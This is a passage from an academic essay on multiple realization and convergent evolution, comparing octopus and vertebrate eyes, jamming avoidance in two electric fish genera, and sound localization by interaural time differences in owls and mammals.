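Polger and Shapiro's verdicts on eyes show how much the answer can depend on which feature is compared. In 2012, they denied that camera eyes and compound eyes (which have many small lenses, like a fly's) were a case of multiple realization, because their light-sensitive chemicals absorb different wavelengths. The eyes therefore detect different light, so they do different things in different ways. Polger and Shapiro's 2016 book accepted the same pair as a case of multiple realization. The verdicts are compatible if the second rests on the optics, since one large lens and an array of small ones are two ways of making an image.

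Critics have objected to the conditions for opposite reasons. Couch argued in 2018 that Polger and Shapiro explain relevance in two ways, sometimes by what the sciences treat as a relevant difference and sometimes by a feature's actual role in explaining the function. Scientists in the same field may also disagree about how to classify things. Polger and Shapiro answered that classifications are evidence of real distinctions but can be wrong. If they are right, a feature's actual role should determine whether it is relevant.

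Mazviita Chirimuuta thought the fourth condition excluded too much. In one experiment, researchers redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of developing ferrets so that visual signals reached the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The ferrets could see, though less well than normal ones. Polger and Shapiro deny that this is multiple realization, because the differences in the ferrets' brains explain only the differences in their sight. Chirimuuta replied that biologists study many systems that keep working when their parts change, and that the condition would probably rule out many of them as cases of multiple realization. Anyone studying convergence who wants to know how much a task constrains the mechanism also needs to know which changes of parts a function survives, including changes too small to count as a new mechanism.

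### Naming the level

Kenneth Aizawa and Carl Gillett defend a more permissive account in *Multiple Realization and Methodology in the Neurological and Psychological Sciences*, which defines realization as a relation between a whole and its parts. The properties of the parts realize a property of the whole if, under given conditions, the parts' contributions give the whole the powers that define that property, and the reverse does not hold. For example, the proteins in an ion channel shift position when the voltage across the cell membrane changes, and this gives the channel its power to let potassium through quickly.

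Aizawa (2022), in *The multiple realization of human color vision revisited*, says a property has more than one realization when different sets of properties produce it in different cases and those sets belong to the same scientific level. The same-level requirement prevents us from counting neurons and the molecules inside them as two realizations of one pain. A simple example of multiple realization is a molecule's dipole moment, which measures how unevenly its charge is distributed. Hydrogen and oxygen molecules both have a dipole moment of zero, because the two atoms in each pull equally hard on the electrons. But oxygen atoms pull harder than hydrogen atoms, so different properties of the atoms produce the same property of the molecules.

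On this account, steel and aluminium corkscrews are a case of multiple realization after all, because different properties of their atoms make them equally rigid. But a trace element that only tints the aluminium yellow adds no further realization, because it contributes nothing to removing corks. Shapiro and Gillett both count only differences that are relevant to removing corks, but Shapiro looks for them in the properties of the whole corkscrew and Gillett in the properties of its constituents.

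Aizawa's main example is human colour vision. Some men have the amino acid serine at position 180 of the opsin in their red-sensitive cones, and others have alanine. The two opsins absorb slightly different wavelengths best, yet both groups pass the Ishihara test, in which people read numerals made of coloured dots. Polger and Shapiro reject the example under their fourth condition because the opsins differ only in ways that make people's colour vision differ. A more sensitive colour-matching test detects such differences in vision. Aizawa answers with transducin, a protein that acts after the opsin has absorbed light. Mutations in transducin probably change its properties, but it acts too late to affect which wavelengths the cone absorbs. Two people could therefore have different transducin and identical colour discrimination. The reply is good in principle, but it rests on an inference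 from the mutations rather than on measurements of people who carry them.

Polger and Shapiro also object that the account makes multiple realization far too common. Aizawa replies that a common phenomenon need not be trivial, and gives sexual reproduction as an example. He is right, but if nearly every pair of organisms differs in some relevant protein, we learn little from finding that a particular pair does. The requirement to name the level is more useful, because we can then say that two systems match at one level and differ at the next without calling them the same or different outright.

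### Edge detection in horseshoe crabs and mammals

Shapiro's dilemma implies that really different mechanisms share few interesting laws. Weiskopf tests this on lateral inhibition, in which strongly stimulated cells dampen their neighbours. Suppose each cell in a row subtracts a tenth of each neighbour's input from its own. The input is 10 for every cell in a dark area, 15 for a single cell in the middle, and 20 for every cell in a bright area. The output is then 8 in the dark area, except for a dip to 7.5 beside the middle cell. The middle cell gives 12, and the bright area gives 16, except for a peak of 16.5 beside the middle cell. The dip and the peak exaggerate the two ends of the ramp from dark to bright. People see such exaggerations as dark and bright stripes called Mach bands, and Weiskopf reports the same effect in cats and horseshoe crabs.

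The circuits differ a great deal. Each side eye of a horseshoe crab is a compound eye with about 1,000 units. In each unit, light-sensitive cells drive a central cell, whose axon sends side branches to neighbouring units through what one anatomist described as a seemingly random tangle of fibres. The central cells inhibit their neighbours and themselves with the messenger histamine. In mammals, the inhibition seems to begin in the horizontal cells of a neatly layered retina. These cells have highly specific connections, use a different messenger (GABA), and don't inhibit themselves. Direct electrical links join them so that they can act as a single sheet. Engineers have also built silicon retinas with lateral inhibition and no chemical messengers.

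Weiskopf concludes that really different mechanisms can follow the same specific law, such as the law that gradients produce Mach bands, and so can belong to a single scientific kind. He admits that lateral inhibition may not fully explain Mach bands, since they seem to be absent at sharp steps in brightness, where simple models predict them. If it doesn't, the argument loses its most striking law, but lateral inhibition still sharpens contrast in all of these systems.

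Shapiro had used the same example in 2004 for the opposite purpose. As Polger and Shapiro recall in *Evidence and Modality*, his book set multiple realization against the thesis that what can realize a mind is strongly constrained. He took the recurrence of lateral inhibition as a sign of such constraints. Weiskopf agrees that constraints exist but thinks they are mostly functional. In Marr's terms, the two claims are compatible, because there may be few good algorithms for seeing edges but many ways to implement them.

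### Which similarities count as evidence

Bechtel and Mundale drew much of their evidence from brain maps. Neuroscientists study vision in macaques to learn about vision in humans, and their success suggests that the two species use the same mechanisms. Sungsu Kim (2002), in *Testing Multiple Realizability*, objected that this is the wrong kind of evidence, because both species inherited the relevant brain structures from a common ancestor. Only traits that arose separately can test whether a function requires a certain mechanism. Aizawa and Gillett add that brain research could guide psychology even if a mental state had several realizations, because researchers can use a well-confirmed account of the parts to rule out or favour hypotheses about the whole.

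Stephen Jay Gould argued that if we could replay the history of life, it would turn out radically differently. Many biologists have cited convergence as evidence against him, but Russell Powell and Carlos Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent Evolution as Natural Experiment*, argue that only some convergences count, so separate origin may not be enough. Two lineages may evolve the same feature because they inherited a way of developing that makes it easy to evolve. If that way of developing was itself an accident of history, a replay from an earlier point might never produce the feature, so the repetition is compatible with Gould's thesis and may even support it. Convergence counts against Gould when it would probably occur across many alternative histories. Powell and Mariscal therefore sort cases by the kind of generalization each one supports.

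The graded lens is a good candidate for evidence against Gould, partly because octopuses and fish build it from unrelated proteins. A shared inherited crystallin is therefore unlikely to have led both lineages to the same design. The difference in proteins hardly matters to how the lens works, but it matters a good deal as evidence that the lens evolved twice. The lens still supports a generalization only about eyes that need a bright, sharp image under water.

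### Three differences between the eyes

The tests agree most closely on the photoreceptors, provided that we take their function to be turning light into a nerve signal. Vertebrate rods and octopus photoreceptors produce opposite signals through different chains of molecules. Each cell does its job through its chain, so the difference is causally relevant and meets Polger and Shapiro's third condition. It also meets their fourth, because it goes beyond any difference in what the cells detect. The octopus's sensitivity to polarization would not count towards the fourth condition, because it is a difference in function. Aizawa and Gillett would also call the mechanisms different at the level of molecules. One could avoid this verdict only by describing both cells very coarsely, as membrane packed with opsin, or by requiring, as Couch does, that their functions match in every detail.

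The tests give different results for lens proteins. Any transparent protein with the right refractive index will do, so under Shapiro's test the two lenses are like the steel and aluminium corkscrews, one mechanism in two materials. They also fail the third condition, because the features biochemists use to distinguish the proteins are not what makes either object a lens. For Aizawa and Gillett, the focusing power has one realization at the level of refractive index and probably two at the level of proteins. Both sides can agree on all the facts about the lenses. If we instead asked how the proteins stay dissolved at such high concentrations, their chemistry would become relevant under Shapiro's test too. There might then be two mechanisms, but the proteins' different ancestry would not be enough to show this.

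The direction of the retina is the hardest of the three, because the answer depends on the function and the system we choose. If the function is to catch an image, direction makes little difference, since light reaches the photoreceptors either way. The difference between inverted and everted retinas is then not part of what makes them retinas, so the comparison fails the third condition. If the function is to process the image inside a small eye, direction matters, because an inverted retina saves space. But the octopus retina does little or none of this processing, so the comparison fails the first condition. If we widened the system to include the octopus's optic lobes, both animals would process images, but in circuits laid out quite differently, and the case for two mechanisms would be much stronger.

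### What the purpose decides

The function, system and level to consider depend on the purpose of the comparison. An engineer who wants to copy a fish lens can ignore its proteins, but a doctor studying cataracts can't, because cataracts form when lens proteins clump together and cloud the lens. Researchers make similar choices when they ask which algorithm a trained neural network uses.

Once someone has made these choices, the rest is a matter of fact. A feature either contributes to the function or doesn't, and researchers can often find out by changing it or by comparing animals in which it differs. Whether two lineages acquired a feature separately also doesn't depend on anyone's purpose.

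We can also test whether a shared label is useful by checking whether discoveries about one case carry over to another. Colin Klein noted in 2008 that discoveries about brittle steel rarely carry over to brittle glass, and he therefore doubted that "brittle" names a single scientific kind. The label "graded lens" is more useful. Someone who knew Matthiessen's ratio for fish, and that an octopus also focuses with a graded sphere, could have predicted roughly the same ratio for the octopus. However, nobody could have predicted a squid's lens proteins from those of a fish.

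## How two groups of electric fish avoid jamming each other

Octopus and vertebrate eyes share their optics but differ in the steps that turn light into a nerve signal. Two electric fish, *Eigenmannia* of South America and *Gymnarchus* of Africa, seem to avoid jamming by the same steps. Each produces a weak electric field with an organ in its tail and finds nearby objects by sensing how they distort the field at its skin, a method called electrolocation. Both discharge in a continuous, nearly smooth wave at a steady frequency, usually between 250 and 600 cycles a second (hertz).

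The ancestors of the two groups of electric fish produced no electricity. *Comparable Ages for the Independent Origins of Electrogenesis* lists jamming avoidance among many convergences between the groups. Kawasaki (2009) adds in *Evolution of Time-Coding Systems in Weakly Electric Fishes* that an ancestor common to most modern fishes had lost the electric sense. The two lineages therefore acquired their electric organs and receptors separately, though both started with the brain of a bony fish.

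When two fish with similar frequencies meet, their signals interfere and each loses some of its ability to electrolocate. In the jamming avoidance response, each then shifts its frequency away from the other's. For example, if a fish at 400 hertz meets one at 398, the first raises its frequency to about 405 and the second lowers its frequency to about 393. The interference then fluctuates faster, so the brain can filter it out more easily. To shift its frequency in the right direction, a fish must determine the sign of the difference, that is, whether its neighbour's frequency is higher or lower than its own.

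### Reading the mixed signal

A fish's receptors never get the neighbour's signal by itself, only the sum of the two. Suppose that at some patch of skin the fish's own signal has strength 1 and frequency f₁, and the neighbour's has a much smaller strength a and frequency f₂. The sum is close to a single wave at f₁ whose amplitude and phase drift slowly:

amplitude ≈ 1 + a cos(2πΔf t)

phase ≈ a sin(2πΔf t)

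Here Δf = f₂ − f₁, and the phase is how far the mixed wave runs ahead of the fish's own, in radians. Reversing the sign of Δf leaves the amplitude unchanged and turns the phase curve upside down. The fish can't tell the sign from the phase alone, because an upside-down sine wave looks the same as the original shifted by half a cycle, and the fish doesn't know when the cycle began. It therefore has to use the amplitude and phase together.

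In this example, the fish's own signal has a frequency of 400 hertz, and its neighbour's signal is a tenth as strong. One wave lasts 2,500 microseconds (millionths of a second), so the largest phase shift, 0.1 radians, is about 40 microseconds. If the two frequencies differ by 2 hertz, the pattern below repeats every half second.

| Time (seconds) | Amplitude | Timing if the neighbour is at 398 hertz | Timing if the neighbour is at 402 hertz |
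|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | unshifted | unshifted |
| 0.125 | about 1 | 40 microseconds late | 40 microseconds early |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | unshifted | unshifted |
| 0.375 | about 1 | 40 microseconds early | 40 microseconds late |

If the neighbour's frequency is lower, the wave runs late while its amplitude falls and early while its amplitude rises. If the neighbour's frequency is higher, the reverse happens. On a graph with amplitude plotted upwards and earliness to the right, the signal traces a loop that runs counterclockwise for the neighbour at 398 hertz and clockwise for the one at 402. A fish that can tell which way the loop turns knows whether to raise or lower its own frequency.

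### Timing without a clock

*Eigenmannia* tells "late" from "early" by comparing the timing at one area of skin with the timing at another. It doesn't use the more obvious reference, the pacemaker nucleus, a cluster of cells in the hindbrain whose regular impulses trigger each discharge.

This works because the two signals reach the skin differently. The fish's own field comes from inside its body and stimulates all areas about equally. The neighbour's field comes from outside and meets the skin at different angles. Because the receptors respond to the part of the field perpendicular to the skin, the neighbour's field stimulates some areas more than others. Suppose the neighbour's signal is 0.1 times as strong as the fish's own at the head and 0.02 times as strong on the trunk. When the wave at the head is 40 microseconds late, the wave at the trunk is only 8 microseconds late, so the head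 lags the trunk by 32 microseconds.

The trunk is then 32 microseconds early relative to the head, so comparing the trunk's timing with the head's gives the wrong sign. The fish compensates by giving more weight to areas where the amplitude changes more. In the example, the head counts five times as much as the trunk. A simple model shows why the weighting works. Suppose two areas receive the neighbour's signal at strengths a and b, and each contributes a vote equal to its amplitude change times its timing difference. The votes add up to a(a − b) + b(b − a), which is (a − b)². This is never negative, so the total cannot have the wrong sign, although it is zero if both areas receive the same mixture. Walter Heiligenberg and two colleagues, who studied *Eigenmannia*, called the arrangement a "neuronal democracy" in the title of a 1978 paper.

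### Kawasaki's experiments on *Gymnarchus*

In 1993, Masashi Kawasaki published experiments testing whether *Gymnarchus* follows the same rules. He silenced the fish's electric organ with the drug curare, which left the pacemaker running, and applied two artificial signals, one to replace the fish's own discharge and one to imitate a neighbour's. *Comparative Analysis of the Jamming Avoidance Response* (Kawasaki, 1996) compares the results with those for *Eigenmannia*.

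The experimenter sets the frequencies of both the replacement signal and the imitation neighbour, so the replacement can differ from the fish's pacemaker. Suppose the pacemaker runs at 400 hertz, the replacement at 410 and the neighbour at 408. A fish that compared the neighbour with its pacemaker would treat the neighbour as higher and lower its own frequency. If it used only the signals reaching its skin, it would treat the neighbour as lower and raise its own frequency. *Gymnarchus* responded to the difference between the two external signals, regardless of its pacemaker's activity, as *Eigenmannia* had in earlier tests.

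The other results also matched. *Gymnarchus* used the order in which amplitude and phase changed. It stopped responding when the experimenter removed the phase difference between areas of its body, as the simple model predicts. It also shifted its frequency in the right direction however the neighbour's field was oriented. Signals from single areas indicated the wrong direction in some orientations, so the fish must have combined information from across its body. Kawasaki concluded that the two fish use identical computational rules.

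He was surprised that *Gymnarchus* lacks an internal reference, because its close relatives the mormyrids, African fish that emit separate pulses, have one. *A History of Corollary Discharge* describes how a mormyrid's brain sends a copy of each discharge command to its sensory areas, where it blocks some responses to the fish's own pulse and strengthens others. *Gymnarchus* has a similar pathway, but it leads back to the nucleus that drives the electric organ and reaches no sensory area. The anatomy therefore supports the behavioural result.

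### Similar wiring in different places

*Gymnarchus* compares phase in its hindbrain. Nerve fibres from the timing receptors fire one impulse per wave, and each fibre splits in two. One branch goes straight to the comparing neurons, and the other goes to a giant cell, which passes the impulse to comparing neurons across a wide area. Kawasaki and Guo identified this circuit in *Neuronal circuitry for comparison of timing in the electrosensory lateral line lobe* (1996). Later work found that each comparing neuron receives just two very large connections, one from each route.

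In *Eigenmannia*, relay cells in the hindbrain pass the timing signals to the midbrain, which compares them. Carr, Maler and Taylor (1986), in *A time-comparison circuit in the electric fish midbrain. II. Functional morphology*, reconstructed the midbrain circuit with an electron microscope. It too has a direct route and an indirect one through giant cells, but each comparing neuron receives several direct inputs.

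Kawasaki takes the similarity as evidence of convergence, since two fish that had inherited one circuit would probably keep it in the same place. A third fish, the mormyrid *Brienomyrus*, supports this view. It compares timing on opposite sides of its body to measure how long a neighbour's pulse lasts, which helps it recognize species and sex. Its circuit has the same two routes and lies in the midbrain, as in the distantly related *Eigenmannia* but not in its relative *Gymnarchus*. The layout thus seems to go with comparing times very precisely, whatever the purpose. All three circuits also use thick, fast fibres and timing cells without the usual branches, and Kawasaki suggests that these features keep the signals quick and accurate. As with the lens, there may be few arrangements of parts that can do such a demanding task.

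Both fish can respond to timing changes of only 0.1 to 0.3 microseconds, but they differ in where in the brain single neurons become highly sensitive to timing. *Neuronal Sensitivity to Microsecond Time Disparities in the Electrosensory System of Gymnarchus* (Matsushita and Kawasaki, 2005) reported that, of 123 hindbrain neurons tested, 60% responded to timing changes of 5 microseconds and 18% to changes of 1 microsecond. In *Eigenmannia*, researchers had found comparable sensitivity only at the last stage of processing, in the diencephalon, a region of the forebrain.

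The control of the pacemaker differs more clearly. *Eigenmannia* raises its frequency by exciting the pacemaker through an input that is normally silent, and lowers it by inhibiting another input that is normally active. *Interruption of pacemaker signals is mediated by GABAergic inhibition* (2007) traced an input in *Gymnarchus* that inhibits the pacemaker and makes the fish stop discharging for a while. That is a different behaviour, so the finding doesn't show how *Gymnarchus* shifts its frequency during jamming. Even among South American fish, a shared algorithm for finding the sign doesn't seem to determine how the pacemaker is controlled. *Apteronotus* only raises its frequency, and does so through the input that *Eigenmannia* uses to lower its own.

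*Shocking Lessons from Electric Fish* (Keeley 2000) presents jamming avoidance in three genera as a case of multiple realization. Under Shapiro's test, however, having the circuit that compares times in the hindbrain in one genus and the midbrain in another would not be enough, because its location need not affect how it works. The pacemaker controls of *Eigenmannia* and *Apteronotus* are a better example, since they raise the discharge frequency by different means. Either way, researchers worked out what these fish do by moving constantly between behaviour and neurons, which supports Keeley's larger point against Fodor, who had used multiple realization to argue that psychology is independent of the sciences of the brain.

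### What behavioural tests can establish

Kawasaki's tests follow Marr's advice to tell algorithms apart by how they fail. Each test removes or falsifies something a possible procedure would need. A replacement signal that differs from the pacemaker would mislead a fish that used an internal clock, and equalizing the phase across the body would prevent a fish from comparing phase between areas of skin. If two species pass and fail the same tests, that is good evidence that they use the same information and combine it in a similar way.

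The strength of the evidence depends on which alternatives were considered, and researchers disagreed about the alternatives even for *Eigenmannia*. For more than two decades, supporters of a rival theory argued that the fish determines the sign of the frequency difference from the shape of the amplitude changes, which may rise faster than they fall or the reverse. Takizawa, Rose and Kawasaki (1999), in *Resolving competing theories for control of the jamming avoidance response*, repeated the experiments behind that theory. They found that *Eigenmannia* needs the amplitude and phase differences to shift reliably both above and below its resting frequency. But amplitude changes alone also made the fish lower its frequency, by an amount that depended on their shape, which could explain the results that had supported the rival theory. *Eigenmannia* therefore has a second process that Kawasaki's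 shared rules do not include. Kramer (2001) adds that adult *Eigenmannia* may respond differently from juveniles or not at all, so the result may not apply to every fish of the species.

Behavioural tests also leave the order of the steps open. A fish might judge the sign separately for each area of skin and then add up the results, or it might combine the cues from the whole body first and judge once. With suitable weights, both methods could produce the same shifts in the same tests. Recordings from neurons can narrow this down. Kawasaki and Guo (1998), in *Parallel Projection of Amplitude and Phase Information*, found that the hindbrain of *Gymnarchus* sends the two cues to the midbrain separately. Carlson and Kawasaki (2004), in *Nonlinear response properties of combination-sensitive electrosensory neurons in the midbrain of Gymnarchus*, reported that single neurons there combine the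 cues, and that many of these neurons respond to one sign more than the other. Later recordings from inside such neurons showed that each cue arrived with its own delay, so that the two excitations coincided when the loop turned one way but not the other.

Kawasaki reports similar mechanisms in *Eigenmannia*, although neurons selective for the sign are rarer in its midbrain. The two fish therefore share processing steps as well as cues. Both process amplitude and timing separately, then combine them to detect the order of changes. "Identical" seems right at that level of detail, but the recordings do not show that every step matches.

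### Whether another algorithm would have worked

Some fish avoid jamming without finding the sign of the frequency difference. Many mormyrids fire straight after a neighbour's pulse, so the two pulses rarely coincide. Field, Petersen and colleagues (2019), in *A JAR of Chirps*, argue that a South American pulse fish, *Brachyhypopomus*, can avoid jamming with chirps, which are brief upward sweeps in frequency. *Apteronotus*, which discharges in waves, simply raises its frequency. A fish needs the sign only if we describe the task more narrowly, as moving a steady frequency up or down, whichever takes it away from the neighbour's.

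Even then, other procedures are possible. A fish could raise its frequency slightly and notice whether the interference sped up or slowed down. Kawasaki's experiment rules this out for *Gymnarchus*, because the fish shifted its frequency in the right direction even though it could not change the artificial signals. A fish could also use its pacemaker as a clock. With a weak neighbour, it would still have to combine amplitude with phase, since phase alone is ambiguous even with a perfect clock, but it would no longer have to compare areas of skin or weigh their signals. The mathematics of the mixed signal therefore explains much of why both fish combine the two cues, but not why neither uses its pacemaker as a clock.

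Electrolocation may explain that. Some objects, including living things, store charge and delay the signal at the nearby skin by a few microseconds, while others change only its strength. A fish that can tell them apart by comparing timing and amplitude across its body already has most of the machinery it needs to find the sign of a frequency difference. *Sternopygus*, a South American relative of *Eigenmannia*, has no jamming avoidance response but can still learn to tell a higher foreign frequency from a lower one. Kawasaki also points out that responses to the tiniest timing changes are too small and slow to do much against jamming, which suggests selection made the timing system so sensitive for some other purpose.

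If so, each lineage evolved a way to compare timing across its skin for electrolocation and later used it to avoid jamming. The comparison could still be convergent, but not because both groups needed to avoid jamming. A need for fine timing also doesn't always lead to the same procedure. Owls and mammals both locate sounds by the difference in arrival time at the two ears, but they seem to compute that difference in different ways.

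## How owls and mammals locate sounds by timing

A sound from the right reaches the right ear slightly before the left. The gap between the two arrivals, called the interaural time difference, is largest when the source is directly to one side, and its maximum depends on head size. Harper, Scott and colleagues (2014), in *The Neural Code for Auditory Space Depends on Sound Frequency*, give a maximum of about 120 microseconds for a gerbil and 690 for a human. For a barn owl it is roughly 200 to 250.

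The animals also use different frequencies. Barn owls compare the timing of sound waves at about 3,000 to 9,000 hertz, while mammals can do so only below about 2,000. In *Population Coding of Interaural Time Differences in Gerbils and Barn Owls* (2010), Lesica, Lingner and Grothe point out that birds and mammals evolved eardrums separately, and with them their sensitivity to these time differences. Even so, researchers assumed for decades that both groups used the same method.

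### Jeffress's delay lines

The American psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed that method in 1948. It relies on coincidence detectors, which are neurons that fire most when signals from both ears reach them at the same moment, and on delay lines, which are axons of different lengths.

Suppose five detectors stand in a row. The left ear's signal enters at the left end and takes 50 microseconds to get from each detector to the next. The right ear's signal enters at the right end and travels the other way at the same speed. If a sound comes from straight ahead, the signals meet at the middle detector. If it reaches the right ear 100 microseconds before the left, the right ear's signal travels farther before they meet, at the second detector from the left. Both arrive there 150 microseconds after the sound reached the right ear. The position of the most active detector therefore gives the direction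 of the sound, an arrangement known as a place code.

In 1990, Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi described such an arrangement in the barn owl's nucleus laminaris, where signals from the two ears first meet. Axons from the two ears enter the nucleus from opposite sides, and the further a signal travels through it, the later it arrives. In the owl's midbrain, sharply tuned neurons form a map of sound directions.

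A pure tone would still be ambiguous. At 5,000 hertz the wave repeats every 200 microseconds, so a 50-microsecond lead at the right ear can't be distinguished from a 150-microsecond lead at the left. At 4,000 hertz, the same right lead can't be distinguished from a left lead of 200 microseconds. Only the 50-microsecond right lead fits both frequencies. Neurons later in the owl's pathway combine frequencies to find the true difference.

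### Peaks outside the natural range

In 2001, David McAlpine and two colleagues published recordings from 520 neurons in the midbrains of guinea pigs. Most of these neurons responded best when sound reached the ear on the opposite side of the head 150 to 300 microseconds before it reached the ear on the same side. McAlpine's group estimated that the largest difference a guinea pig's head can produce is about 150 microseconds, so most of the neurons responded best to differences outside the animal's natural range. Under Jeffress's scheme, neurons tuned to differences that never occur would have no use.

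Harper, McAlpine and colleagues later used a wider range for the guinea pig, with a maximum of 245 to 330 microseconds. Many of those peaks fall within this range, but at low frequencies most still fall outside it.

McAlpine's group found a possible use for such neurons. The peaks were broad, but the response changed fastest near a time difference of zero, so a small movement of a sound in front of the animal made a large difference to the firing rate. A simplified formula for the response of one neuron to a tone shows the advantage:

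response = ½ [1 + cos 2πf(d − p)]

Here f is the frequency, d is the time difference and p is the time difference at which the neuron responds most. When a gerbil hears a 1,000-hertz tone, a neuron with its peak at zero gives its full response to a sound straight ahead and 86% of that at either extreme of the natural range. Its response changes little and is the same for left and right. A neuron with its peak at 200 microseconds, about the average Lesica and colleagues measured in gerbils, gives 29% of its full response at one extreme, 65% straight ahead and 94% at the other extreme.

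A louder sound would also raise the firing rate, so activity on one side of the brain isn't enough to determine a sound's direction. Comparing the two sides can resolve the ambiguity, because activity rises in the left half of the brain and falls in the right half as a sound moves to the right, whereas a change in loudness affects both halves alike. In this two-channel scheme, the balance between two large populations of neurons gives the direction, regardless of which neurons in each population fired.

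Lesica and colleagues tested whether it matters which neurons fire by trying to work out the time difference between the ears from recorded activity. They used 112 neurons from one side of the midbrain in gerbils and 58 from the midbrains of barn owls. For each species, they tested nine time differences, spaced according to how finely the animal can locate sounds. One decoding method used information about which neuron had fired, and the other only added up all the activity. Both worked well for the gerbil. For the owl, the first method worked well, but summing got worse with each neuron added, because neurons that respond most to different time differences cancelled out each other's changes in activity.

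This is good evidence that the two populations carry the information differently. But the recordings came from different parts of the midbrain and from neurons that respond to different frequencies, so the difference may not apply to birds and mammals in general.

### The dispute over inhibition

If mammals have neurons with such distant peaks, something must delay the signal from one ear relative to the other. Brand, Behrend and colleagues (2002), in *Precise inhibition is essential for microsecond interaural time difference coding*, proposed that inhibition does this. They recorded from the gerbil's medial superior olive, the mammalian counterpart of the nucleus laminaris, and applied strychnine, which blocks the inhibitory messenger glycine. They concluded from the drug's effects and a computer model that precisely timed inhibition helps set each neuron's response to time differences.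 *Predicting the Influence of Axon Myelination on Sound Localization Precision* (2022) adds that blocking inhibition moves the peaks towards zero. Inhibition could move the peaks away from zero by cutting off the early part of the excitation from the opposite ear, so that the sound has to reach that ear even earlier for the two signals to coincide.

Other evidence counts against this role for inhibition. Palanca-Castan and Köppl (2015), in *Change in the coding of interaural time difference along the tonotopic axis*, cite work on slices of gerbil brain in which removing the inhibition had no systematic effect on the neurons' tuning. They also note that researchers dispute whether inhibition can be precise enough. Removing inhibition barely moved the peaks in a simulation in *Binaural Processing Deficits Due to Synaptopathy and Myelin Defects* (2022), but inhibition is central to a model in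 *Spiking Neural Network Models of Interaural Time Difference Extraction* (2025). Other proposed sources of delay include differences in the length or insulation of axons and in how quickly waves travel along the two inner ears.

The dispute over how the delay arises concerns Marr's implementation level. Either inhibition or axon length could produce the same set of peaks, and the rest of the brain could use those peaks in the same way. Resolving the dispute would therefore not settle whether mammals compare two totals.

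### How head size and frequency affect the best code

Harper and McAlpine (2004), in *Optimal neural population coding of an auditory spatial cue*, simulated a population of noisy neurons to find which arrangement of peaks would most accurately represent the time differences an animal naturally encounters. For small heads and low frequencies, the best arrangement had two groups of neurons with peaks outside the natural range. For large heads and high frequencies, it had peaks spread evenly within that range, much as Jeffress proposed. For humans, the best arrangement changed from the first to the second at about 400 hertz.

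The best way to encode direction depends on the largest time difference between the ears multiplied by the sound's frequency, which gives the largest fraction of a cycle by which the sound at one ear can lag the other. For a gerbil at 1,000 hertz, this is 0.12, so each neuron's response curve is much wider than the natural range of time differences, and the neuron is most informative when that range falls on the slope of its curve. For an owl at 5,000 hertz, it is at least 1, so each neuron's response rises and falls within the natural range, and the total response on one side of the brain could be the same for several directions. If the neurons' peaks are spread evenly across the range, some neurons are on a steep part of their curve whatever the direction.

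Harper and colleagues later compared the model with recordings from five mammals. The model predicts that most peaks lie outside the natural range when the product is below about 0.12. The table gives the corresponding frequency for each animal and the share of measured peaks below it that were outside the range.

| Animal | Largest time difference (microseconds) | Frequency limit (hertz) | Peaks outside the natural range |
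|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo rat | 105 | 1,143 | 48 of 56 (86%) |
| Gerbil | 120 | 1,000 | 28 of 34 (82%) |
| Guinea pig | 245–330 | 369 | 69 of 94 (73%) |
| Cat | 250–325 | 387 | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| Macaque | 470–575 | 209 | 51 of 78 (65%) |

The model also predicts that as the product rises from 0.12 to about 0.5, the peaks first gather around zero and then split into two groups inside the natural range. Above 0.5, they should spread out evenly. Guinea pigs, cats and macaques all showed parts of this sequence, which neither Jeffress's scheme nor the two-channel scheme predicts. The macaque's peaks did not differ significantly from an even spread above about 1,000 hertz, although finding no difference is weaker evidence than finding a predicted pattern.

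The fit was far from exact. The peaks were much more scattered than in the model, and one group it predicts for the macaque at 800 to 1,000 hertz did not appear. Cats changed from one arrangement to the next at higher frequencies than predicted. Harper and colleagues suggest that this is because cats, as predators, concentrate on sounds in front of them, but they offered this explanation only after seeing the data.

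### One task or two?

Owls and gerbils both find the direction of a sound from the time difference at the ears, which makes them seem to perform one function with two algorithms. Including the size of the head and the frequency of the sound in the description reveals two different tasks. The gerbil has to distinguish time differences that cover about an eighth of a cycle on each side, while the owl's cover a full cycle or more. If Harper and McAlpine are right, the same standard of accuracy favours a different code in each case. The contrast between owls and gerbils would then not show that the task doesn't determine the code, because the two animals have different tasks. This is the problem of grain that Bechtel and Mundale raised, applied here to the description of the function.

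One could abuse this approach by adding detail to the function until every mechanism had its own task. It seems legitimate here because anyone can measure an animal's head size and hearing range without looking at its neurons, and because these measurements led to new predictions about the neurons. "Two tasks" is still a simplification, since the product of head size and frequency varies continuously, and a single macaque covers most of the sequence as the pitch of a sound rises.

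If this product were all that mattered, a bird listening to low frequencies should use the same code as a small mammal. But Lesica and colleagues cite evidence that the barn owl uses a Jeffress-like code at low frequencies too, contrary to the model. Chickens differ from both owls and mammals. Palanca-Castan and Köppl made 124 recordings from the nucleus laminaris of 25 chickens, mostly at frequencies that mammals also use. At middle and high frequencies, the neurons seemed to form a map based on the slopes of their response curves rather than the peaks. Below a few hundred hertz, the results fitted no existing model. Palanca-Castan and Köppl suggest that each species' way of life shapes its code. Ancestry may also matter, since crocodilians, the closest living relatives of birds, seem to have delay lines too. Owls could have inherited delay lines and kept them at frequencies where another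 system would work better.

The role of head size is also in doubt. *The natural history of sound localization in mammals* (2014) argues that the position of the peaks depends on frequency in many species, regardless of head size. *A common periodic representation of interaural time differences in mammalian cortex* (2018) reports similar responses from the cortex of humans and guinea pigs, even though a human head produces much larger time differences. These responses were measured across whole populations of neurons, which can hide differences between individual neurons, but they are hard to reconcile with a code fitted closely to each animal's head. Sound frequency has better support than head size as an influence on the code.

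### Sounds that vary in more than direction

Harper and McAlpine's model is also limited because it varies only the time difference. Outside the laboratory, an animal has to locate sounds that also differ in pitch and loudness, often against background noise. Goodman, Benichoux and Brette (2013), in *Decoding neural responses to temporal cues for sound localization*, tested the effects of varying the mix of frequencies and adding background noise. They simulated up to 480 neurons, with peaks distributed as in guinea pigs or cats, and compared several ways of working out a sound's direction from the neurons' activity.

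In the guinea pig simulation, comparing activity in the two halves of the brain worked well when the test sounds matched the calibration sounds, but much worse when their mix of frequencies differed. A time difference of 100 microseconds is 5% of a cycle at 500 hertz but 10% at 1,000 hertz, so the same direction produces a different balance of activity. A method calibrated on a hiss will therefore place a low rumble too near the middle. Background noise caused a similar error.

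Choosing the most active neuron, the most literal version of Jeffress's scheme, also did badly because single neurons are unreliable. The best method compared the whole pattern of activity with the average pattern for each direction. It kept track of which neurons had fired, but the neurons did not need to form a map. Goodman and colleagues concluded that the variety among the neurons provides useful information that is lost when their activity is added up.

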